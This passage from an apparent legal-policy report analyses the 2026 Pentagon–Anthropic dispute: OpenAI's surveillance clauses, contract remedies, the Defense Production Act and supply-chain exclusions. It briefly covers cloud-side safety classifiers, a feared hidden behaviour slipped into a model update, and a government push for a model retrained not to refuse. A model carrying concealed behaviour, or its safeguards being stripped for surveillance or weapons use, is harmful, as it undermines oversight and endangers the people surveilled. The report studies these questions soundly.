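For intelligence work, the original agreement requires the handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and department directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose". All of these already bound the department. The agreement gives no dates to fix which versions apply, apart from the years in the statutes' titles, and the president can amend the executive order acting alone. In re Arkansas calls the list of specific laws "window-dressing" and points out that the department could choose which of its components runs the system. Military intelligence units outside the NSA follow department procedures that no court reviews.

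The agreement also forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". Almost any monitoring programme has some constraint, such as an approval form or a time limit, so the ban would rule out very little. "Private information" could also leave out data bought from brokers, since the Pentagon's manual treats information that anyone can buy as publicly available. A final sentence excludes domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act and other law permit it, which again restates existing law.

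Within days, OpenAI announced an amendment stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The department "understands" this to prohibit deliberately tracking or monitoring them, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Only this clause clearly goes beyond existing law, because agencies generally regard buying such data without a warrant as lawful. A Pentagon unit that used OpenAI's model to score a million residents from purchased location records would very probably breach it.

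The amendment still leaves gaps. Because it uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", an agency can describe Americans' data as incidental to a search for foreign agents. The department could make the weaker argument that the opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, but that reading would make the express mention of purchased data pointless. The ban also does not protect everyone in the country, since "U.S. persons" leaves out foreign students, temporary workers and undocumented immigrants, and "nationals" adds only a small group, chiefly people born in American Samoa.

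OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as contract wording. It runs the model in the cloud with its own safety systems, including classifiers, programs that flag or block certain requests. It does not install models on "edge devices" such as drones, and it says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. The California court found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's use of Claude in this way. In *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, reproduced by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI criticizes other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies.

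Classifiers would help most with requests whose wording is plainly objectionable. A request to summarise one man's movements looks the same whether a court approved the surveillance or an officer was curious. Keeping the model in the cloud stops it from running on a drone that has lost its connection, but a model in a data centre could still send instructions to drones that are online. If a classifier blocks a lawful request, the department can object that it paid to use the model for all lawful purposes, and the published clauses do not settle who would prevail.

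### How this differs from what Anthropic wanted

Anthropic asked for two exceptions that would apply whether or not the law allowed the use. It did not need to fix a version of any statute or directive, because neither exception referred to one. Its difficulty was the loose wording of the exceptions themselves. OpenAI's terms borrow more precise language from existing law, at the cost of depending on what that law allows. Here is how the two approaches would apply to four cases:

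| Use | Anthropic's two exceptions | OpenAI's published terms, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a million residents from purchased data | Forbidden | Very probably forbidden |
| Tracking one American through purchased data | Probably allowed, since it is not mass surveillance | Forbidden if deliberate |
| Building files on all foreign students in the country | Unclear: Anthropic referred both to "domestic" surveillance and to "Americans" | Not covered by the ban on domestic surveillance |
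| A drone swarm that picks its own targets, with nobody able to stop it | Forbidden | Allowed unless law or policy requires human control, though cloud-only hosting may make it impractical |

OpenAI's amended surveillance clause is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because it protects individuals. The Pentagon accepted it, which is hard to reconcile with a general objection to limits beyond the law, or with the report that the department had wanted Claude to analyse such data. The department may have found a promise phrased as its own understanding of the law easier to accept than a company's prohibition. It may also have been more willing to compromise after losing a supplier. On weapons, though, OpenAI gave the department most of what it had asked Anthropic for.

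Neither Google nor xAI appears to have published contract language comparable to OpenAI's. Hegseth's remark that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns does not show what they signed. Without the texts, outsiders cannot tell whether their contracts contain any limits.

In re Arkansas suggests a different kind of limit, under which a supplier could review each new type of use and withdraw its product from the bad ones. This would avoid arguments about what old statutes mean, but it is close to the veto that the Pentagon said it would never accept.

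Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, explain why a military might resist a supplier's limits. Even a supplier that means no harm can constrain its customer through refusals, updates that change the model's behaviour, or the threat of withdrawing the model. Wei and Shu propose that the state own the software that assigns tasks, enforces rules and records decisions, so that it can replace one company's model with another's. Their argument is conceptual, not experimental. If the proposal works, it also weakens the case for forcing suppliers to drop their limits, because a department that could change models easily would lose little when one company refused a particular use.

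### What a supplier can do about a breach

Before a supplier can respond to misuse of its model, it has to find out about it. On classified systems, few of its employees, if any, may have the clearance and access to see what users are doing. Civilian contracts can also limit what suppliers see. The June version of GSA's clause required technical controls to stop a contractor's staff from viewing government data, which includes prompts and answers, during normal operations. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked whether this prohibited human review for safety or abuse. There are good reasons to keep a company from reading an agency's prompts, but doing so can also keep the company from detecting misuse.

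If an employee with clearance reports that an agency is using a model for something the contract forbids, the supplier under an ordinary FAR contract submits a claim to the contracting officer, who works for the agency it is accusing. It can then appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The standard commercial terms require the supplier to keep performing during the dispute. If it cuts off the model and later loses the case, it has broken the contract, and the government can terminate for cause. A serious breach by the government might excuse the supplier, but it would have to risk stopping work before any court had ruled.

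OpenAI says it could end its agreement if the department violated the terms, "as with any contract". Most private contracts allow this, but a company ordinarily cannot stop performing a standard federal contract during a dispute. OpenAI may be in a stronger position if its agreement is an other transaction or if it negotiated an express right to terminate. The clauses it has published do not include such a right.

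A supplier that sues an agency for breach might gain little even if it wins, because courts generally award money in contract cases against the United States and do not order the agency to stop. The supplier usually has to show what the breach cost it, and an agency that misuses a model still pays for the use. The harm falls mostly on the people under surveillance, who are not parties to the contract. The supplier might lose employees or customers because of the misuse, but those losses are difficult to prove, and courts often treat them as too remote to compensate.

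State secrets can also prevent a court from resolving a contract dispute. In General Dynamics v. United States (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, judges could not examine the contractor's defence without exposing state secrets. The Supreme Court held that the courts should leave the parties where they were when the lawsuit began. A supplier that needed classified logs to prove a breach could similarly be left without a ruling.

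The government, by contrast, can end a contract under the standard terms "for its sole convenience" without having to prove anything. It must pay for work done and reasonable costs, but not for the profit the supplier expected. It can even end a contract because the supplier insists on its red lines, as long as it does not act in bad faith, which courts rarely find. The supplier has no matching right unless it negotiates one. The March GSA draft would have made this imbalance explicit by giving the government an irrevocable licence.

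A supplier's safest choices therefore come before signing and at the end of the term. It can decline work it expects to go wrong, ask for a right to suspend service, or keep contracts short and refuse to renew them. Even a short contract may contain options that let the government extend it without asking again. Refusing to renew breaks no contract, but Hegseth threatened in February that the government might not need the company's consent.

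## Can the Defense Production Act force a company to supply its model?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) can probably force a company to keep selling the Pentagon a model it already sells. It is much less clear that the Act can force the company to drop its red lines, and no court appears to have ruled on the question. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February, he did not publicly say which of the Act's powers he meant. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) assumed he meant Title I, which lets the president direct private companies' production and sales. Rozenshtein argued that the answer depends on what the government demands.

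President Biden had already applied the Act to AI in October 2023, when he used Title VII, which covers information-gathering, to make developers of the largest models report on their training, their safety tests and their models' weights. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. Rozenshtein thinks this history makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But reporting is a much milder duty than supplying a product, and Republicans had called even the reporting rule "overreach".

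### The two powers in Title I

Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the president two powers in its opening provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4511(a). The priorities authority lets him require that contracts or orders he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" take priority over all others. To ensure that priority, he may also require any company he finds capable to accept and perform them. The allocations authority lets him distribute services, facilities and materials "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence.

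The priorities authority determines whose order a company fills first. Agencies use it regularly, including to buy software, and neither side in the Anthropic dispute questioned that. The allocations authority determines who gets how much of something. The government used it during the Korean War to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian production. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the highest military appeals court, who says the government has barely used it since. Baker describes its wording as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

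Only the allocations authority mentions "conditions". The priorities authority lets the president require a company to accept an order and fill it first, but it does not expressly let him rewrite the terms of sale. A dispute over red lines is about those terms, so the government would have to argue either that the priorities authority covers them by implication or that the allocations authority applies.

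### How an order would reach a developer

The president has delegated most of these powers. Under a 2012 executive order, the Commerce Department handles most industrial goods and services. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016) sets out the system Commerce runs for using the Act. Commerce has authorised the Pentagon to put priority ratings on its own contracts for industrial resources, according to NDIA, a defence trade association. Ratings have sped up deliveries of equipment such as body armour and mine-resistant vehicles. The Pentagon could therefore probably send Anthropic a rated order by itself. It could not issue an allocation order alone, because a Commerce official must sign it and Commerce must first draw up a plan that assesses the effect on the civilian market.

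A rated order is a purchase order with a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the regulations. The rating is either DO or, for the most urgent programmes, DX. DO orders take priority over unrated orders, and DX orders take priority over both. The supplier must delay lower-priority orders if it cannot otherwise deliver on time. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), a supplier had 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. In some emergencies the deadline could be six hours.

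The supplier normally has to accept. It may not charge the government more, or impose different terms, than it would for a comparable unrated order. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can manage. It may reject the order outright only in five situations, and only if it treats its customers alike:

- the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment"
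- the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform
- it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years
- the buyer, if it is not the US government, makes the item itself
- accepting would break another Commerce order under the Act or related laws

These grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so a developer's best defences under the regulations depend on a department that answers to the same president as the Pentagon.

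Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine would mean little to a large AI company, but its executives would not want to risk prosecution. The government can also ask a federal court to order the company to comply.

Under section 4557, a company is not liable for damages or penalties that result from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A developer that slowed its service to hospitals and banks to make room for the Pentagon could use this as a defence if those customers sued. The makers of Agent Orange, who had supplied the herbicide to the military under compulsory orders, later asked the government to repay what they had spent settling veterans' claims. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the section gave them a defence against liability but did not entitle them to repayment.

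Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, told Rozenshtein's readers that a company resisting an order would most likely comply under protest, to avoid criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Judges can sometimes grant one within days.

### When the government has to find a shortage

Section 4511(b) requires the president to make two findings only when the government uses Title I to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the defence need cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

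An order to one developer to supply the Pentagon would not control general distribution in the civilian market, because it would cover only one company's sales to a military buyer. It is also unclear whether access to a model is a "material". In 1991 Congress added services to the allocations authority in subsection (a) but left subsection (b) referring only to materials. The Act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to using them. That may cover software that the customer installs, but it fits less well with a model that the developer runs in a data centre.

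The history supports the narrow reading. In 1953, as the Korean War was ending, Congress kept the priorities and allocations powers for defence production but withdrew them from the civilian market except in cases of real hardship. President Trump's order of March 2020 found that ventilators and protective equipment met the test because the government was about to control their distribution to hospitals across the country. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the finding as a precondition for using Title I in general, which is broader than the statute's text.

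The government might have to make a finding if it told all the main developers how much computing capacity they could use for private customers. That would be an attempt to control a civilian market, although a court would have to decide whether computing capacity counts as a "material" under the Act.

Scarcity also matters because, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions*, Commerce will issue allocation orders only if supply is too short to meet defence needs through priority ratings, or if ratings would cause severe and prolonged economic disruption. Commerce wrote this rule and could amend it, but unless it does, a company can argue that the department must follow it.

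### What a dispute over oil showed about court review

The fullest recent test of a Title I order concerned Sable Offshore, a Texas company that wanted to restart an oil pipeline on the California coast. The pipeline had been shut since it burst in 2015, and state regulators were blocking the restart. Sable asked the Energy Department to order the company to operate the pipeline. On 3 March 2026, the date on Anthropic's formal designation as a supply chain risk, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026) that such an order would override conflicting state laws. The office accepted Sable's account of the facts without checking it. The Energy Department issued the order later that month.

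In April, state judge Donna Geck kept an injunction against Sable in place, writing that nothing lets a company under a DPA order "violate other laws" (Los Angeles Times, *California judge rebukes Trump-backed plan that bypasses state authority*, 2026). But on 19 August, federal judge Stephen Wilson ruled that the order overrode any state law that conflicted with Sable's ability to operate the pipeline (Los Angeles Times, *Judge allows controversial oil company to continue pumping, strips California of oversight*, 2026), although he also fined Sable almost $1.5 million for breaking an earlier court settlement. Wilson rejected California's argument that the government lacked the facts to justify using the Act (Santa Barbara Independent, *Trump White House Trumps State of California in Fight over Sable Offshore*, 2026).

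Wilson's ruling would help the government defend an order to an AI developer, because it suggests that judges will not closely examine whether national defence requires an order. It would help less in showing that the Act allows the order, because courts decide for themselves what a statute means, and the Justice Department's own opinion acknowledges that they must look for its "best reading". The case was also about whether Sable, which wanted its order, could ignore a state's rules, so it did not test whether the government could make an unwilling company change its own rules.

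*New DOJ OLC Opinion Authorizes Broad Use of the Defense Production Act*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes the Justice Department's opinion as making the Act a tool for displacing contractual as well as state-law obstacles to energy production. The Pentagon might argue that a usage policy is also a contractual obstacle. But a usage policy sets a company's own terms for selling its product, which is different from a contract with an outsider that stops the company from doing what it wants to do.

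### Priority access to the existing service

If the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to serve its requests ahead of everyone else's, on the usual terms, the text of the Act and decades of practice would support the order. Anthropic already sells the service, and the order would change only who is served first. The Pentagon could also use a new rated order to keep buying after a contract ended, so Anthropic could not escape simply by refusing to renew. This weakens the advice that a supplier should keep its contracts short.

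Anthropic would have few grounds to contest such an order, except over delivery dates. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear language from Congress before they read a statute as giving the executive a vast new power. The doctrine would not help Anthropic, because the statute's language is clear and the power is old. The First Amendment would not help either, because the order would not make the company say or build anything new.

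But the order would not give the Pentagon what it wanted in February. The Pentagon already had Claude, and if it bought on Anthropic's regular terms, the two red lines would still apply. The rule against imposing different terms on rated orders would not remove limits that apply to every customer. Priority would matter more in a war or a shortage of computing capacity, when the developer could not serve every customer.

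### The same model without the contractual limits

Rozenshtein thought the government was most likely demanding that Anthropic supply its model, unchanged, for all lawful uses. The dispute would then be about whether the usage policy is part of the product.

The government would argue that the model without the usage policy is the same product, because its weights and capabilities are unchanged and the policy is purely contractual. It could add that Anthropic had already changed its terms for the Pentagon several times, so they were hardly "regularly established". If a court still accepted those terms as a ground for rejecting the order, Commerce could direct that the ground did not apply.

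The government could also use the Act's allocations authority, whose phrase "upon such conditions" seems to allow a condition that the supplier not enforce its usage policy. Commerce's allocation rules allow a "directive" that requires a company to take or refrain from particular actions. Rozenshtein thinks this broad language arguably favors the government, though he also reports Bullock's view that neither side has "a slam dunk".

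Anthropic would reply that it may reject the order because it does not sell Claude without the two limits to anyone. It could point out that the same two limits apply to all its customers, even though the rest of the policy varies. It could also argue that the Act lets the president require a company to accept an order only to assure the order's priority, which concerns timing. The power to decide who is served first does not obviously extend to what the buyer may do afterwards.

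The allocation rules also give the company better arguments than Rozenshtein's account suggests. Allocation requires a shortage that priority ratings cannot fix, and Claude was not in short supply. The government might claim a shortage of *unrestricted* models, but by that logic any refusal to sell on the buyer's terms would create a shortage, and other developers had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms. Another rule bars suppliers from imposing terms different from those they used before the order, which suggests that the old terms, including the red lines, would continue. The government could answer that the rule stops suppliers from making their terms worse for the buyer but does not entitle them to keep their old terms.

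The major questions doctrine could be decisive. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used it against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Anthropic would argue that Congress has never decided whether private models should direct weapons or analyse Americans' data in bulk, and that a 1950 statute about production would be an odd place to find the answer. The government has two good replies. Title I is an explicit power to compel, unlike the vague provisions that have usually failed this test. And Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. The tariff case weakens this second reply, because it also began with a declared foreign emergency.

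The First Amendment would probably add little to the company's defense. In Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to make law schools give military recruiters the same access as other employers, even though the schools objected to the military's policy on gay service members. The Court held that the law regulated what the schools did, not what they said. An order to sell a finished product without two contractual terms looks similar. The company would have a stronger claim if it could prove that the government issued the order to punish it for its public statements.

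A court that followed the regulations closely would probably side with Anthropic, while one that gave full weight to the statute's phrase "upon such conditions" would side with the government. If Commerce rewrote the regulations first, the court would be left with only the statute's wording, and the government's chances would improve.

### A model retrained to stop refusing

Removing a clause from a contract does not change how Claude responds, so the Pentagon might also want a model that does not refuse. Anthropic would have to train a replacement, so an order for one looks much more like an order for a new product. A company may normally reject an order for something it does not supply.

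The government would start with the Act's definition of "services", which includes the "development" of a critical technology item. It could say that it was ordering development work, which Anthropic plainly does. It could also point out that in June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude for national-security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material, and that the company worked with the government after Claude refused requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If Anthropic already adjusts refusals as a service to government customers, it has weaker grounds for rejecting the order.

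Anthropic would say that adapting a model for agreed purposes is different from removing its safeguards for purposes the company rejects. Baker reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe the government can use the Act to make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. He disagrees, writing that if Congress had intended such a power, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The major questions doctrine also supports a narrow reading of the Act. It is a stronger objection to a demand to remove safeguards than to a change of contract terms, because that demand is further from anything Congress had in mind. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's failed attempts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, but he adds that the government would have a better legal footing under the Act, which at least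 grants a power to compel.

The government might instead ask for a version of the model that already exists. AI developers often train versions that do not refuse requests, to test what their models can do. Such a version would not be a new product. But if the developer had made it only for its own use and had not supplied it to anyone in the previous two years, it could reject the order unless Commerce directed otherwise.

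Title I excludes "contracts of employment", so the government could order Anthropic to retrain Claude but could not order any engineer to stay and do it. If enough engineers resigned, the company might truthfully say that it could not carry out the order.

#### Is training a model speech?

The First Amendment matters most if the government orders a company to retrain its model. The Constitution generally prevents the government from making people express views they reject. Anthropic would argue that choosing what a model will help with is an editorial decision, like a publisher's choice of what to print, and that an order to remove refusals about surveillance or weapons would make the company write the opposite of what it believes. In 303 Creative v. Elenis (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples, because the sites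 would be her own expression. This ruling helps Anthropic, since a retrained model would also be custom work. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Court recognised that some decisions by algorithms about what to show users are protected expression, though several justices doubted how far this protection went.

The government would answer that a model is a tool, and that a targeting analyst who uses one isn't hearing Anthropic's opinions. Nobody outside the department would see the output or attribute it to the company. Many of the changes made in training also have little to do with opinions. An order to make the model better at reading radar images, for example, would be hard to call compelled speech.

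The First Amendment argument is therefore stronger for some refusals than others. It is strongest where the refusal expresses a moral judgement, such as declining to draw up a list of dissidents, and weak where the refusal is only caution about reliability. This is a problem for Anthropic, because Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because the models were not reliable enough. Even if a court found compelled speech, the government could still win by showing a compelling need and no less restrictive way to meet it. National defence would satisfy the first requirement, but the second would be very difficult to meet because there are other suppliers. Rozenshtein regards the whole question as unsettled.

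### Why the threat could work without an order

The government does not appear to have issued a DPA order against Anthropic, and instead excluded the company from contracts under other statutes. But an unused power can still change what companies agree to. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth only needed to make the threat believable, not to win in court, and quotes Baker's observation that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result through consultation.

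The uncertainty hurts the company more than the government. A company that receives a threat has to consider criminal penalties, a fight with a major customer and worried investors, and it may have only days to decide. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days, fewer than the regulations would have allowed for an ordinary rated order. The government risks very little by making a threat, since a court will rarely review an order that nobody has issued. It also has a reason not to issue one, because a loss in court would narrow the power in later disputes, while an untested power can still put pressure on companies whose lawyers think it might apply.

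The government already used this kind of informal pressure during the Vietnam War, when it often asked manufacturers to put military work first without issuing formal orders. McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late as a result, and Eastern Air Lines sued. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that the informal requests could excuse the delays, partly because everyone knew the government could have compelled the company to comply.

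Despite the threat, Anthropic publicly refused two days later. It is less clear whether the threat influenced other companies. OpenAI signed its agreement on the day the deadline expired, but it has not published an account of whether, or how much, the DPA came up in its negotiations.

### Can a supplier be both a risk and indispensable?

Like Amodei, Rozenshtein finds it hard to reconcile Hegseth's threat to exclude Anthropic with his threat to compel it, because a DPA order assumes that the technology is important enough to national defence to justify compelling access.

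As policy, the two can fit together. A military that depends on one company's model is vulnerable if the company may withhold it, and the more useful the model is, the more vulnerable the military becomes. The government could remove the danger by taking control of the terms or by finding another supplier. Hegseth presented these as alternatives, and the six-month phase-out announced in February showed that the department could consider Claude undesirable and still need it for a while.

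The government would face a legal difficulty if it tried both to compel a company to supply its model and to exclude that company. A rated order requires an official to determine that supply from the company would promote national defence, while exclusion requires an official to determine that its products endanger government systems. Each determination would be evidence against the other. If the government issued a DPA order for Claude after the March designation, it would have to explain why the Pentagon should rely on a product the Pentagon had just called a danger. An order for a retrained model would be easier to explain, because the government could say that retraining removed the danger, but it would also have the weakest basis in the Act.

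### When the Act expires

Most of the DPA, including Title I, expires unless Congress extends it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), Congress has extended it at least 53 times since 1950. Congress has let it lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025.

The Defense Production Act's current expiry date is 11 December 2026. Section 2004 of the stopgap funding bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) of 1 September, extended it from 30 September. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that the president signed the bill on 2 September.

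No further extension had become law by 5 December. The White House has asked Congress for another stopgap that would run to 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26* reported that Representative Joe Courtney, a Democrat from Connecticut, predicted on 5 December that Congress would extend funding into March. But CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that lawmakers had not agreed on a plan as of 30 November. Extending agency funding would not by itself extend Title I. Any new bill would need a separate provision for the DPA, because Congress wrote the December date directly into the Act in the September measure.

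If Title I lapsed, the Pentagon could not use it to issue a new order to a developer until Congress revived it. The protection from liability would remain in force, because section 4557 is one of four provisions without an expiry date.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688) would extend the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031 and amend Title I. Sponsors from both parties introduced it on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's threat, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. The Senate had no companion bill by mid-August.

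The bill would delete "or appropriate" from section 4511(a), so the president could use Title I only for what he deems *necessary* to national defence. This would help a developer whose rivals offered the Pentagon similar models without the limits, because it could ask why the government needed its model in particular. The president would still decide what is necessary, however, and Wilson's ruling on the pipeline suggests that a court might accept his judgment.

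Another change would confine some uses of Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service takes this to mean that the president could invoke Title I only in those circumstances, but the bill adds the condition only to subsection (b), which concerns control of the civilian market. It also adds a one-year limit that the president could extend by up to 180 days. An order to supply a model to the Pentagon would not fall under subsection (b), either today or under the bill.

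The bill would also raise the maximum fine for disobeying an order from $10,000 to $100,000 and let agencies "waive or revise relevant regulations" to buy critical technologies faster under Title I. If AI models count as critical technologies, an agency might use that power to waive the rules that let suppliers insist on their regular terms or reject orders for products they don't sell. Those rules are Anthropic's best defence against an order to supply Claude without its red lines, so the bill could leave the company worse off on that question even though it narrows Title I overall.

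## Can the government exclude a supplier that insists on limits?

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from defence contracts instead of compelling it to supply Claude. It relied on two statutes that let officials keep risky suppliers out of government systems, and Anthropic challenged each exclusion in a different court. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in California struck down the exclusion made under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a power that only the Pentagon has. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). For now, the government can exclude a supplier because of the supplier's limits, but only under FASCSA.

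### What each statute requires

Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that the Pentagon could be attacked through the information technology it bought on a global market. The section covers the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system to spy on or degrade it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for using the power described the source of the danger as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

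FASCSA followed in December 2018, the year after the government ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product, so as to spy through it or interfere with its use.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
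|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary and the secretaries of the armed services | The head of any executive agency |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Which acts count | Sabotage, maliciously adding a function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding a function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Which purchases | Information technology for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons | Information technology in general, including cloud services |
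| Warning to the supplier | None | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless an urgent national security interest requires speed |
| Less intrusive measures | A written finding that none is reasonably available, and an explanation to Congress | The same |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |

Section 3252 does not require officials to warn a supplier, presumably because most of its intended targets are foreign and have no right to due process. It relies on checks inside the government, including a risk assessment by the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence. FASCSA also has internal checks. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must jointly recommend the exclusion, but the agency must then notify the supplier of that recommendation.

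Just Security describes section 3252 as a tailored power to override the Pentagon's usual contracting process and protect its most sensitive systems. It does not let the defence secretary exclude a company from other agencies, or make contractors give up business with the company that is unrelated to those systems. Hegseth's order of 27 February went much further, barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

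### Why the California court rejected the first exclusion

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in section 3252. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its negotiator. He wrote that Anthropic's restrictive terms amounted to "an operational veto" and so met the definition. Lin replied that the definition concerns covert acts and hacks, not "overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She called the Pentagon's reading "breathtakingly broad" because it would let the secretary label as a risk any supplier he found too difficult to trust.

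Michael also warned in the memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government later stopped defending that claim, because Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government still worried that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the department tests each model and decides whether to install it, and that many other suppliers could try to hide something in an update. The worry had some basis, because testing cannot rule out every hidden behaviour in an AI model. But the government offered no evidence that its tests would miss such a change, or that Anthropic was more likely than other suppliers to attempt one.

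The Pentagon also made procedural mistakes. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, and his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. Michael, who was responsible for research, wrote the risk assessment that the regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence. The government argued that these errors were harmless, but Lin disagreed because Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information, and Congress might have responded differently if he had briefed it properly.

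She also found that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael wrote the justification the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on Tuesday. The Pentagon had previously granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and had recorded no supply chain concern. The Pentagon's account also changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. In April the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, a newer model, and press reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

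The government's best argument was that even if the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, Claude could still reach it inside other companies' products, with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum had not given this reason, and said that ordinary procurement rules appeared to deal with risky subcontractors. But the rule she quoted as an example applies only to companies that the government has already debarred, suspended or otherwise excluded, and it exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include the ordinary version of Claude.

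The Pentagon could instead have required in its contracts that any AI model used in the work be available for all lawful purposes. That would have kept Claude out of those contracts without declaring Anthropic a danger, so Lin's conclusion about less intrusive measures holds up better than her example.

### Was the exclusion retaliation?

Anthropic also argued that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for speaking publicly. It had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

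The government argued that the case involved a contract dispute and no speech, and that it would have reached the same conclusion about risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin held that a company can negotiate a contract and contribute to a public debate at the same time, and that the proper limits on government use of AI are a matter of public concern. As evidence of motive, she cited the officials' own words. Hegseth's announcement attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum said the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The same two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone treating them as a threat.

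The best evidence against her finding is Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February, which suggests that accepting "all lawful uses" would have avoided the designation. Lin read a later government filing as conceding that it would not have, because the government stated there that the Pentagon feared tampering whatever the contract allowed. But the ultimatum is better evidence of what Hegseth wanted in February, since the filing describes the government's position in the lawsuit.

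A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but not why a defence contractor should have to stop selling Anthropic something unrelated to the military, or why agencies with no national security role had to drop Claude within days. The finding of retaliation is therefore strongest for the broad orders of 27 February and weaker for the formal designation that followed.

Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that this standard did not apply because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract, and that Anthropic would win even if it did. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

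Lin also found that the government had violated due process by publicly labelling Anthropic a security risk and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first telling it why or hearing its reply. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". That decision required the government to give notice and a chance to respond unless it could show real urgency. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it had sued. Lin thought the company could readily have cleared up the Pentagon's misunderstanding about access to installed models.

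Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had no authority to order agencies to stop using its products, and she ruled for several agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps. Her injunction permanently blocks the designation under section 3252 and the two orders of 27 February, but it does not require the Pentagon to use Claude. As MeriTalk reported, the department can still choose another supplier by lawful means.

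### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the second exclusion

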